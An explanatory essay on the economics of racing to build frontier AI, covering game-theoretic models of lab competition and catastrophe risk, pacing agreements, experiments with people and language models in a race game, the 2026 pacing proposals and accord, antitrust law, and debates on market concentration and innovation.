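Gan repeats the three-lab calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule then lowers the risk to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the earlier calculation. The racing hurdle is 1.7% a month, about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. Rivalry still makes the labs move much faster than they would jointly choose to, but it adds far less risk.

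If the assumed danger is below about 12%, the model can't explain why labs would spend only half their computing power on research. At 10%, for example, *V* is 0.63% when they spend half. Three labs require 0.75% even without a prize, so they would race faster than assumed. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5% to 10%, which would be below the 12% threshold. But the survey questions aren't specifically about a full-speed takeoff, which should be more dangerous than the average future.

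The length of the takeoff also matters. A short takeoff packs the same danger into fewer months, so each month of delay means more exposure and removes less hazard overall. If a full-speed takeoff took 12 months and the contest stayed the same, three labs would race at the 95% limit, and the risk would be 79%. If it took 36 months, they would devote 33% to research, and the risk would be 66%.

### The prize and the hazard externality

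Two forces, the contest for the prize and the hazard externality, make racing labs move faster than they would under a common rule. The hazard externality is the part of the danger from a developer's speed that falls on others, which the developer therefore ignores. With three labs, each ignores two thirds of the hazard it adds. Gan removes each force separately, starting from the 75% case.

| Forces acting on three labs | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Probability of catastrophe |
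|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 33% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.75 | 0.33% | 12% |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.06% | 6% |

The contest accounts for either 91% or 39% of the 69-percentage-point gap in risk between racing and the common rule, depending on whether it is removed before or after the hazard externality. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, a drop of 63 points. Removing the externality first lowers the risk from 75% to 33%, and then removing the contest lowers it by another 27 points. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65%.

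The order matters because the two forces multiply. The contest raises the hurdle from 0.25% to 2.75%. A lab that counts only a third of its hazard then needs a reduction three times as large to justify the same sacrifice, which raises the hurdle to 8.25%. Without the contest, the externality would raise the hurdle only from 0.25% to 0.75%.

If full speed carries a 25% risk, removing the contest closes 69% of the gap when done first and 20% when done after removing the shared danger, an average of 44%. Which of the two is the bigger problem therefore depends on how dangerous the technology is and on which is removed first. In the 75% case, removing either one alone would close more than half the gap, so a policy that addressed only one could still achieve a lot.

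### How much danger an extra lab brings

The table for two to five labs assumes that the industry's total hazard is fixed at any given research share, so each of three labs contributes a third of it and each of four contributes a quarter. Adding a lab therefore changes the risk only by changing how fast the labs go. This assumption isolates the effect of competition, but the table doesn't estimate how much danger another lab would add.

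The alternative is to fix the hazard per lab. Each lab then contributes as much as it did when there were three, so a fourth adds a third to the total if nobody changes speed. A lab also goes on counting a third of the hazard it creates, however many rivals it has. For this case, the hurdle becomes:

*V* = 3*r* + 3*κ*(1 − 1/*N*)*π*

With the same values as before, the hurdle is about 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. It falls after three because a head start adds less to each lab's chance of winning when more labs compete. Each lab's expected payoff also shrinks, which makes the lost chance a larger proportion of it, but beyond three labs this effect is weaker than the first. A fourth or fifth lab can therefore make every lab spend a smaller share on research. In Polborn's earlier model, competitors also became more careful as their number grew, and the total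 risk fell.

In Gan's model, if four labs all kept their research at 50%, cumulative hazard would rise by a third, from 1.386 to 1.848, and the probability of catastrophe would rise from 75% to 84%. The slightly lower hurdle offsets only part of this increase. Gan calculates the total for one to five labs and finds that it rises with each added lab, but this is a numerical result for these settings, not a general theorem.

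Adding a lab therefore raises the risk under both ways of counting, but for different reasons. With a fixed total, the newcomer makes the other labs hurry. With a fixed amount per lab, beyond three labs, the added risk comes from the newcomer's own systems, even though it slows the others down. A safety standard for the newcomer would address the risk from its systems but could leave the pressure on its rivals unchanged.

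### Publishing every finding

Gan also considers what would happen if every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable. All the labs would then share one frontier, so each would have the same chance of winning the prize however much research it did.

Publication would also remove the hazard externality. Suppose one of three labs does extra research that would bring its own finish forward by three months if it kept the findings private. Because the lab accounts for a third of the industry's hazard, this would add as much danger as moving all three labs forward by one month. Publishing the findings would bring everyone's finish forward by one month, so the danger would be the same, but the lab would save one month instead of three and gain nothing on its rivals. It would therefore weigh the full value of a month against one month of discounting, as a common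 rule does. The labs would slow to the same pace as under that rule, with a 69-month takeoff and a 6% risk.

This condition is much stronger than releasing a model's weights, which need not reveal how the developer trained it. It also has to hold completely. A six-month delay in publication could give a lab a six-month head start, which would multiply its odds against a rival by about 1.6 with Gan's value of *κ*. A lab could also read everyone else's findings while keeping its best work secret. Someone would therefore have to check whether labs were withholding work, and the incentive to cheat would return as soon as they could hide it.

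Foreign rivals are another problem, and Gan's model leaves them out. The AI Futures Project estimates that American developers lead Chinese ones by four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. It would take that long partly because Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms. Publishing everything would give them the algorithms directly, while American labs would take 51 months longer than if they raced.

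The AI Futures Project therefore prefers an international agreement under which all AI research is published. If the United States acts alone, the project recommends requiring publication mainly for safety research. It adds that the downside of requiring more depends on how many of the secrets Chinese companies would steal anyway.

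## Whether a few close rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, a common rule would slow the labs dramatically, but a government or some other body would have to impose it. Without such a rule, the labs can slow down only by choice. Whether they do so depends on how close the race is and how soon each lab would notice a rival speeding up, as well as on how many labs there are.

### What a lead changes

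Two closely matched rivals can race harder than one leader with many distant followers. In Armstrong's model with full information and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. If two developers are 0.1 apart, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If the leader is instead 0.6 ahead of the closest of ten followers, the chance is 40%.

Suppose two close rivals each have half of one market, while in another market a company far ahead of its ten followers has half and each follower has 5%. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, is 5,000 for the first market and 2,750 for the second, so in this example the less concentrated market is the safer one.

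A government might therefore want to help one developer pull ahead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies what happens when computing power becomes cheaper for one developer or for all. Each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety, and its chance of winning equals its share of total performance. A parameter, *θ*, sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The researchers solved the model numerically and tested their claims at many settings, so the results are patterns, not proofs.

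A very large subsidy to one developer brings the chance of disaster close to zero. Its rivals can hardly compete, so it can win while putting most of its cheap computing power into safety. This result assumes the prize for winning is fixed. A developer that also valued a better system for its own sake would have a reason to keep putting computing power into performance.

Smaller subsidies can make a disaster more likely. Unless *θ* is low, a modest price cut for one developer has this effect at first, because performance grows faster than safety.

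Jensen and colleagues also consider a developer that is twice as good as its rival at turning computing power into performance. If a government can halve the price of computing power for only one of them, and the trade-off between safety and performance is steep, it does better to help the stronger one. Helping the weaker one would narrow the gap and make both cut corners on safety. With the steepest trade-offs, the government does best to help neither. But if the trade-off is weak and either developer's system could cause a disaster, helping the weaker one is safer, because falling further behind would push it to take more risks.

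Even subsidising the more careful developer can be a mistake. Suppose one developer expects to lose twice as much from a disaster as its rival does. A subsidy puts the careful developer further ahead, and the reckless one cuts corners to keep up, which may add more risk than the careful one can offset. Subsidising the reckless developer instead reduces some of the pressure on it to cut corners, and the careful one is less willing to sacrifice safety in response. Subsidising the reckless developer was safer at many of the settings the researchers tried.

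Emery and colleagues find that the risk generally rises as more of it depends on the precautions of the developer that loses the race. The loser tends to be the weaker developer, which takes more risks, and each developer is also tempted to rely on the other's precautions. A lead is therefore most reassuring when only the leader's system can do serious damage.

### Stopping for good

In the models so far, developers choose once and cannot react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other as they race. Both advance at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm earns more when its own technology is better and less when its rival's is. While either firm is advancing, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Once both have stopped, the danger is over and they keep earning from what they have built.

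If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither will go past the point at which it would choose to stop if its rival's technology were frozen at the same level. Suppose both firms reach this point and one stops. The other will stop too, because the extra profit from continuing against a frozen rival no longer justifies the danger. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping. With more than two firms, each one that stops can likewise expect the rest to follow. But if the danger is low compared with the profits, the firms may never reach such a point.

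The race can go on much longer if news travels slowly. A firm that stops loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the hazard is constant and both firms would stop at once if they could see each other. Racing forever becomes a possible equilibrium when the average delay before a firm notices is longer than:

(*λ* − *α* + *β*) / (*rα*)

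Here *λ* is the hazard (1 in the example), *α* is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit (0.5), *β* is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it (0.25), and *r* is the discount rate (0.1). If these are yearly rates, each year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster, and the critical delay is 15 years. With a hazard of 0.6, the critical delay would be 7 years. Labs would surely notice a rival's permanent stop within 7 years, so slow detection alone wouldn't prevent an agreement in this example.

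Doubt about the rival does more damage in Fudenberg and Koh's next case, where each firm might be a fanatic that never stops. With the same yearly rates and an 8% chance that the rival is rational, rational firms could either both stop immediately or race forever if news takes more than about 2.3 years on average. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they race forever in every equilibrium. If it takes less than seven months, it becomes worthwhile to stop first, and two rational firms become less likely to race forever as each grows more confident that the other is rational.

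Moderately fast news is harmful here because a firm loses little by waiting. Each firm would rather its rival stopped first, so neither does. Very fast news solves this problem because a rational rival would respond almost at once. The firms can accept odds as low as 8% only because racing on would almost certainly ruin them. With a less dangerous technology, they would need more trust.

### Slowing down and speeding up again

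Real labs can pause and later resume. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in a second model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where each of two firms can choose any speed from zero to one at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed, *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within the limit set by safety research. If it goes past that limit, the danger lasts until safety research catches up, even if the firm pauses.

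If both firms keep to the speed of safety research, each gives up some growth in profit but is hurt less by its rival's progress, so the net cost to each is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that slows down alone gives up (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival's progress hurts it as much as before. In one of the paper's examples, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, so slowing down costs each firm 0.5 if both do it, and costs a firm 1 if it does so alone. The outcome depends on how these costs compare with the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing as unattractive as it actually is.

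| Effective hazard | What the firms can settle on |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| 0.5 to 1 | Racing or pacing |
| Above 1 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In the middle range, both firms would prefer to slow down together. At an effective hazard of 0.9, two evenly matched firms are worth 16% more if they both slow down than if they both race. But if a firm expects its rival to race, it does better by racing too. An agreement could help because it only has to change what each firm expects the other to do, without requiring either to act against its own interest.

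Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms have to hold back less. If *g* rises to 0.9, the two boundaries fall from 0.5 to 0.1 and from 1 to 0.2. Unless the hazard is constant, patience also helps, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

When one firm is ahead, the follower races until it catches up, while the leader either races on or waits. Waiting means giving up its lead before the two can pace together. The leader does this only if its technology isn't too far beyond the safety limit, because otherwise waiting would cost too much profit and leave it exposed to danger for too long. In Armstrong's model, a lead lets a firm be careful without losing, but here it also gives the firm something to lose by slowing down. Close rivals have more reason to race, but they give up less by agreeing to stay level.

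Hidden progress makes such agreements fragile. The paper considers a fixed delay between building a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see the model. A firm could race in secret throughout this delay and gain a lead before its rival responds. With the same values and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing can last under the paper's formula only if the delay is at most 0.61 units of time. A firm that cheated for that long would earn about 1.8 times as much as it would by keeping to the agreed speed. If the hazard were above 1, pacing could survive any delay, and below 0.5, no delay would be short enough.

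*Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, could work inside the firms and reveal the firms' progress before release. In the paper's model, an AI system becomes dangerous only when a firm releases it. But a system could also escape control during testing, so the model may understate the benefit of this arrangement.

### How people and language models race

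Fernández Domingos and Han's race experiment gives some evidence on whether people react to each other as these theories assume. In each round, players made safe or unsafe moves. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

A safe move earned 1.0 if the rival also played safe and 0.6 if it didn't. An unsafe move earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2.0 against an unsafe one. Whoever had advanced further won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of this was the maximum risk for that group multiplied by the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe.

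The table gives a player's average payoff under these rules if each side sticks to one kind of move.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Always unsafe against an always safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 |

A player who always plays safe against an unsafe rival gets about 5. At a maximum risk of 10%, unsafe play is therefore better whatever the rival does. At 60% or 90%, a player choosing only between always safe and always unsafe play does best by matching its rival, much as in the middle range of the pacing model. But a player could also make a single unsafe move. If the rival never responds, that move would win the whole prize in a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, with only a 10% chance of a setback, which is worth about 99. Restraint therefore depends on players expecting their rivals to respond.

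The main analysis covers 338 participants in 172 pairs. When a player was level with their rival and had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe move nearly doubled after the rival made one. Players who opened with an unsafe move were also more likely to make unsafe moves later. Participants' willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict how they played.

The researchers compared these results with an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread. Under the model's standard settings, unsafe play falls from 98% when the maximum risk is 60% to 2% when it is 90%. People showed no such drop, and a version of the model with much more random behaviour fitted them better. The experiment also left out shared risk, a central feature of the race between labs. A setback hurt only the player whose moves had caused it, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold back to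 avoid a shared disaster.

Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. The table compares how often seven models and the human participants made unsafe moves in the first five rounds.

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

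The models varied less from race to race than people did, and similar averages could come from different ways of playing. The researchers also checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. Showing it the payoffs for each round raised its unsafe play from 52% to 61%, although the game hadn't changed.

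A further set of races had three to five companies. With no personality in the prompt, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33% of the time when it was last. When the prompt described an executive near the top of a risk-taking scale, it made unsafe moves more often as a leader (63%) than in last place (50%). Unsafe play didn't consistently rise or fall as the number of companies grew.

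Adding companies also changed the payoffs. If everyone played safe, each company earned 0.33 a round in a group of three but lost 0.20 a round in a group of five, so the races can't isolate the effect of an extra competitor. They are also better evidence of how models respond to prompts than of how companies would behave.

### What fewer firms make easier

An agreement is easier to keep if cheating ends it quickly. Suppose the two bakeries that each earn 100 a week by staying closed on Sundays agree to do so every week. A bakery that secretly opens earns 120 a week until the other notices, and then both open and earn 90 each. If the other notices after one week, the cheat has gained 20 and loses 10 in every later week, so it is worse off overall after three weeks of both opening. If the other takes ten weeks to notice, the cheat gains 200 first and takes 20 weeks to lose it.

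Cheating on an agreement to slow down is easier to detect when there are fewer labs to watch. Each lab also has to trust fewer rivals. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that they all do is 81% with two rivals but only 39% with nine. In Gan's main case, each lab also bears a larger share of the danger it creates when there are fewer labs.

These advantages apply to the firms that could break the agreement, which may include some not yet at the frontier. By Raschka's count, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind in early December. If three leading labs paused for a year, their followers might catch up, even if they progressed more slowly without new models to learn from. A long agreement might therefore need many more parties than a short one, which might need only three.

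### When one lab slows down alone

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan calculates what happens if one of three racing labs slows down and the other two adjust. At the start, each lab uses 50% of its computing power for capability research, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

| Restrained lab's research share | Rivals' research share | Risk with one lab restrained | Risk if all three follow the limit | Share of the common rule's gain |
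|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

The first row shows the pace that the labs would choose together. A lab that adopts it alone nearly stops capability research, while its rivals still use 35% of their computing power for it. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, compared with 69 under a common rule. This is a substantial reduction, but the lab that slows down has very little chance of winning the prize.

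Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a credible commitment by one firm slows its rivals. Gan finds the same for a large commitment, but the response can be much too small to replace a rule. A smaller commitment could even make rivals speed up. When one lab slows down slightly, each rival becomes more likely to win. If the prize is most of what a rival could gain, it has less need to hurry. But if its ordinary business is also worth a lot, its better chance of winning can make speed more rewarding.

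In Gan's model, rivals slow down in response to a small restraint only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times each lab's ordinary business, where *N* is the number of labs. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. The threshold rises to 3 times the ordinary business with three labs, 8 times with four, and 15 times with five, so restraint is more likely to spread in a concentrated industry. Gan's main case has three labs and a prize worth exactly 3 times the ordinary business, so a small restraint doesn't change the rivals' speed.

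Gan argues that a voluntary pledge by all three labs wouldn't hold either. At the coordinated pace, a further month of delay removes only 0.25% of cumulative hazard, but a racing lab would need a reduction of 8.25% to accept the delay, so each lab would gain by speeding up again. But in Gan's model, each lab chooses one research share for the whole takeoff and can't punish another for cheating. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the threat of a renewed race can hold an agreement together if the danger is high enough and cheating is detected soon enough. The case for a binding rule is therefore strongest when labs can hide their progress.

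### The pacing proposals of 2026

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh quote his answer, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that such a pause would be better but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to achieve.

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing frontier AI. It had 1,386 signatures by September. That month, Amodei called for slower development to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that government intervention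 might mainly protect the established companies.

In November, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined possible legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the labs and let the government block risky training. Labs might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside the labs would make progress harder to hide, provided that rivals or a regulator learned what they found. A compulsory wait would limit speed directly. Labs would not have to trust each other to wait voluntarily, which matters because companies have already abandoned some of their own pledges.

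The agreement that companies have signed is weaker. The American president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with the heads of five AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chip designer Nvidia. Each company promised to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that these controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee provide further checks. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI.

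Gan estimates that if the accord led every lab to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing labs would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4%. Audits might instead make safety research more productive. A 25% increase in productivity would lower the risk to 63% if the labs kept the same speed, but they would speed up, and the risk would rise to 66%.

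The accord doesn't require any particular amount of safety research, so these figures are not forecasts of its effect. The model also probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up. Its labs care only about what they have at the end of the takeoff, so in the first case they take all their computing power away from customers. Real labs would be less willing to do that because they need revenue. The model doesn't measure how well the audits would catch dangerous systems.

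Audits could make a later agreement on speed easier by showing how advanced each company's unreleased models are. But the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so they may still not know whether a rival is racing in secret.

### What competition law allows

American courts generally condemn agreements between competitors to fix prices or restrict output without considering their benefits. They judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan cites Department of Justice guidance that applies this more lenient test to certain research joint ventures and to standards development. An agreement on how to test models for dangerous capabilities would fit most easily into that category.

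An agreement to slow down research is harder to classify. It doesn't fix prices, and in Gan's model it leaves more computing power for customers at any given level of capability. But customers would wait longer for better models, so a court might treat the agreement as a limit on output or innovation.

The companies couldn't defend an agreement to slow down by arguing that competition is dangerous. The National Society of Professional Engineers tried this defence in the 1970s for its ban on competitive bidding among members, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that the rule of reason doesn't allow a defence that competition itself is unreasonable. A law that limited the speed of development would avoid much of this problem, because the companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing among themselves.

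The White House Accord covers safety controls but doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, so it avoids the kind of agreement that would be hardest to defend. Its signatories still plan to meet regularly to set standards, and Gan cites the law firm Crowell & Moring on the antitrust concerns this may raise. A safety agreement is easier to monitor when there are few companies, but price fixing would be easier too. Gan therefore distinguishes agreements on safety and the pace of research from agreements on prices or output, and doesn't claim that an exemption from competition law would be harmless.

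## Whether concentration speeds up or slows down innovation

In most of the race models, extra rivals make developers hurry, so mergers between labs should slow AI development. But economists have argued since the 1940s about whether concentrated industries innovate more or less than competitive ones. If large firms with secure profits innovate faster, a merger could bring dangerous capabilities sooner.

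### Schumpeter and Arrow

In 1942, the economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that large companies had done more to raise living standards than small firms in fierce competition. In *Competition and Innovation*, Shapiro (2012) explains why size might help. Suppose a research project costs 200,000 and cuts the cost of making each unit by 1. The project pays off for a firm that sells a million units, but not for one that sells 50,000, unless the small firm can grow or license the method to others.

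Schumpeter also thought firms need the prospect of temporary market power to invest in research. If rivals immediately copied every new product and cut their prices to cost, the inventor would not recover its research spending. He argued, too, that established firms can finance research more easily. Shapiro thinks venture capital has made this advantage much less important, though it may still matter at the AI frontier because entry costs so much.

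By contrast, the economist Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1962 that a monopolist has a weaker incentive to innovate than a newcomer, because a new product partly replaces profits the monopolist already earns. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) explains this "replacement effect" in detail. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 from its existing product and would earn 150 from a better one. Inventing the better product raises its profit by 50. A newcomer that invents the same product and takes the whole market gains 150, because it had no profit to lose. If the research costs 80, it is profitable for the newcomer but not for the monopolist.

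Arrow assumed that nobody could copy the invention and that no rival could invent it first. Gilbert adds an exception for new products. A monopolist can sell the old and new versions side by side to customers with different budgets, as a lab might sell a flagship model and a cheaper one. If the two together earned 260, the monopolist would gain 160 from the invention, more than the newcomer's 150.

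### An incumbent that expects a rival

In 1982, Gilbert and David Newbery asked what happens when a newcomer could get the invention if the incumbent doesn't. Suppose the old product would still compete with the new one. The incumbent would earn 150 if it owned both, but if a rival owned the new one, each firm would earn 60. The incumbent would therefore pay up to 90 for the invention to keep the rival out, while the rival would pay at most 60 for it. The incumbent can outbid the rival because competition would reduce the industry's total profit from 150 to 120.

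Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, points out that the incumbent could win even if it were worse at research. If its research cost 40% more than the newcomer's, it could spend 84 to match the newcomer's maximum effort and still come out ahead.

Gilbert lists several conditions that this result depends on. The firm that spends the most must be almost certain to get the patent, and the patent must block every other way into the market. The newcomer must also be unable to sell the patent to the incumbent. If it could, the two would share the extra 30 that a monopoly earns. With an equal split, each would end up with 75 after the newcomer won, so winning would be worth 75 to either firm and the incumbent would lose its advantage in the bidding.

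Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that uncertainty about who will succeed can restore Arrow's result. An incumbent that thinks a newcomer will probably fail expects to keep most of its old profit without inventing anything. The table shows how much the incumbent in the example would gain from inventing the product first, depending on how likely the newcomer is to invent it if the incumbent doesn't.

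| Newcomer's chance of success | Incumbent's gain if the old product still sells | Incumbent's gain if the old product becomes obsolete |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 25% | 60 | 75 |
| 50% | 70 | 100 |
| 100% | 90 | 150 |

The newcomer would gain 60 if the old product still sells and 150 if the new one makes it obsolete. The incumbent has more to gain than the newcomer only if the old product still sells and the threat exceeds 25%. A dominant firm's incentive to innovate therefore depends heavily on whether it expects someone else to do so, which its market share alone doesn't show.

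A lead can also change how hard firms compete. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) argue that a follower that can't catch up may drop out if research experience accumulates and luck matters little. Gilbert compares the leader to the front boat in a sailing race, which only has to stop others from passing. When luck matters more, followers keep competing, and some work harder than the leader. The AI frontier looks more like this second case, since Google recently narrowed its gap with the leader.

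### The inverted U

Schumpeter and Arrow could both be right, at different levels of competition. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) studied 311 companies listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. They grouped the companies into 17 industries and counted their American patents, weighting each patent by how often later patents cited it. They measured competition as one minus the industry's average profit margin, so a score of 1 meant that prices only just covered costs.

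Across 354 yearly observations of these industries, patenting followed an inverted U, rising with competition up to a score of about 0.95, or a profit margin of about 5%, and falling beyond that. The fitted curve implies that an industry with a 10% margin would produce about 36% fewer patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin about 44% fewer.

Innovation can also change competition, for example if a successful inventor drives others out of business. The researchers therefore used changes in competition that came from privatisation, European trade liberalisation and action by the British competition authority, and still found an inverted U.

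Their explanation uses an industry with two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Suppose a leader earns 100 and a laggard earns nothing. When the firms are level, they might collude and earn 50 each, or compete until neither earns anything.

| | Level firms collude | Level firms compete fully |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate gain from pulling ahead | 50 | 100 |
| Immediate gain from catching up | 50 | 0 |

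Competition encourages firms with similar technology to innovate, because they want to escape it by pulling ahead. It discourages a firm that has fallen behind, because catching up would put it in a price war, although it would also give the firm another chance to pull ahead. When competition is weak, evenly matched firms have little reason to innovate, so firms in most industries stay evenly matched and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is intense, firms soon stop being evenly matched, so most industries have a laggard that more competition would discourage from innovating.

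Aghion and colleagues found that patenting was higher, and the inverted U steeper, in industries whose firms had similar productivity. The leading AI labs also have similar technology, so on this theory competition for customers should currently push them to innovate faster. However, the theory assumes only two firms. In it, the leader never does research because the laggard would copy it immediately, whereas AI labs that are ahead keep building better models.

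### Evidence from carmakers

Later studies disagree about the inverted U. *Competition and Innovation in Automobile Markets* (Ghosal and Ni, 2015) describes a 2013 study by Hashmi that looked for it in 116 American industries between 1976 and 2001. Hashmi found that patenting fell slightly as competition increased, with no inverted U. But in 2006, Hashmi and Van Biesebroeck had found one between carmakers' market shares and their innovation.

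Ghosal and Ni followed nine carmakers in the American market from 1969 to 2012. The combined market share of General Motors, Ford and Chrysler fell from around 80% to about 45%, mostly because Toyota, Honda and Nissan expanded. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, calculated from the nine firms' shares, fell from nearly 3,000 to about 1,000. Ghosal and Ni estimated how each company's patents responded to its own market share and to the index in the previous year, controlling for economic growth, environmental rules, other major events and the company's earlier patenting.

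Carmakers with larger market shares patented more, as Schumpeter would expect. A 10% increase in a company's market share, for example from 10% to 11%, was associated with about 1.4% more patents. Carmakers also patented more when the market was less concentrated, and a 10% fall in the concentration index was associated with about 2.5% more patents. The estimates imply that a typical company would get about 166 patents a year at the highest concentration in the data and 212 at the lowest.

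The three American companies account for most of the concentration result. When the index fell by 10%, their patents rose by about 10%, while the German companies' patents fell slightly and the Japanese companies' showed no clear change. When Ghosal and Ni controlled for general changes over time differently, the estimated effect of concentration on all nine companies almost tripled. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size, and even the direction may hold only for American carmakers facing Japanese competition.

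### Why the number of firms is a poor guide

Shapiro argues that Schumpeter and Arrow are compatible because Schumpeter stressed the reward after an invention and Arrow stressed the profit before it. A firm has the strongest incentive to innovate if it would sell little without the invention and a lot with it. For that to happen, customers must be willing to switch to a better product, and the firm needs some protection against rivals copying it. Firms also need the ability to innovate, which they can sometimes improve by combining their skills or equipment. None of these conditions depends directly on market concentration.

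The inverted U is weak support for allowing a merger. Shapiro points out that it was found using industries much broader than the markets in which firms compete, and that "more competition" in the accompanying theory means less collusion between two firms. In that theory, innovation would stop completely if the two firms merged, because the merged firm would have no rival to escape from and imitators would prevent it from extending its lead.

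There is broader evidence that competitive pressure makes firms more efficient. Shapiro cites Bloom and Van Reenen's survey of managers at more than 700 medium-sized firms, which found that poor management was more common where competition was weak. The finding concerns ordinary efficiency more than major inventions. *Beyond Schumpeter vs. Arrow* (Baker 2007) quotes the economist Massimo Motta's view that the only robust conclusion is that monopoly does worse than competitive market structures.

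A merger between direct rivals can weaken the incentive to innovate even if neither is a monopolist. Suppose a lab expects a new model to bring in a profit of 100, with 60 of that taken from one rival. If the two labs merged, the model would add only 40 to their combined profit. The merger could still speed up research if one lab had spare computing power and the other had better researchers. If customers never switched between the two labs, a merger would bring any such gain without much loss of incentive.

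Shapiro gives the example of Genzyme and Novazyme, which were the only companies developing enzyme replacement therapies for Pompe disease, a rare genetic disorder, when they merged. The Federal Trade Commission decided in 2004 not to challenge the merger, and its chairman argued that research had established no general causal link between competition and innovation. Shapiro replies that a merger between the only two rivals in a line of research should be presumed harmful unless the companies can show an offsetting benefit.

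### Less time for safety work

Slower innovation is a drawback for most products, but it may be a benefit for AI, because faster progress leaves less time for safety research before dangerous capabilities arrive. If competition speeds up capability research, the extra innovation that antitrust authorities hope for could increase the risk of losing control. Concentration could instead increase that risk if large firms with secure market positions innovate faster.

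Arrow's replacement effect probably won't slow a dominant lab much, because new AI could earn far more than the lab's current models. Suppose the lab earns 100 from its current models and could earn 10,000 from AI that does most office work. It would gain 9,900 by building that AI, only 1% less than the 10,000 a newcomer would gain. The effect matters more for small improvements to a chatbot than for the systems people worry about most.

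A monopolist might still go more slowly, like the single lab in Gan's model, because no rival could get there first. But merging the three leading American labs wouldn't create a monopolist if Chinese or open-weight developers could overtake the merged lab. It would still have reason to hurry, with the computing power and researchers of three companies. Merging the leaders is therefore more likely to slow AI down if it leaves them with no close rival anywhere.

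Extra time helps only if someone uses it for safety research, so market structure's effect on that research matters as well as its effect on the speed of innovation.

### Safety research that rivals can copy

Safety research is also a form of innovation, and a lab may struggle to keep its benefits to itself. In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) argued that competitive markets produce too little knowledge because it is expensive to discover and cheap to copy. Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and using it tends to reveal it. Selling it is also difficult, because buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free.

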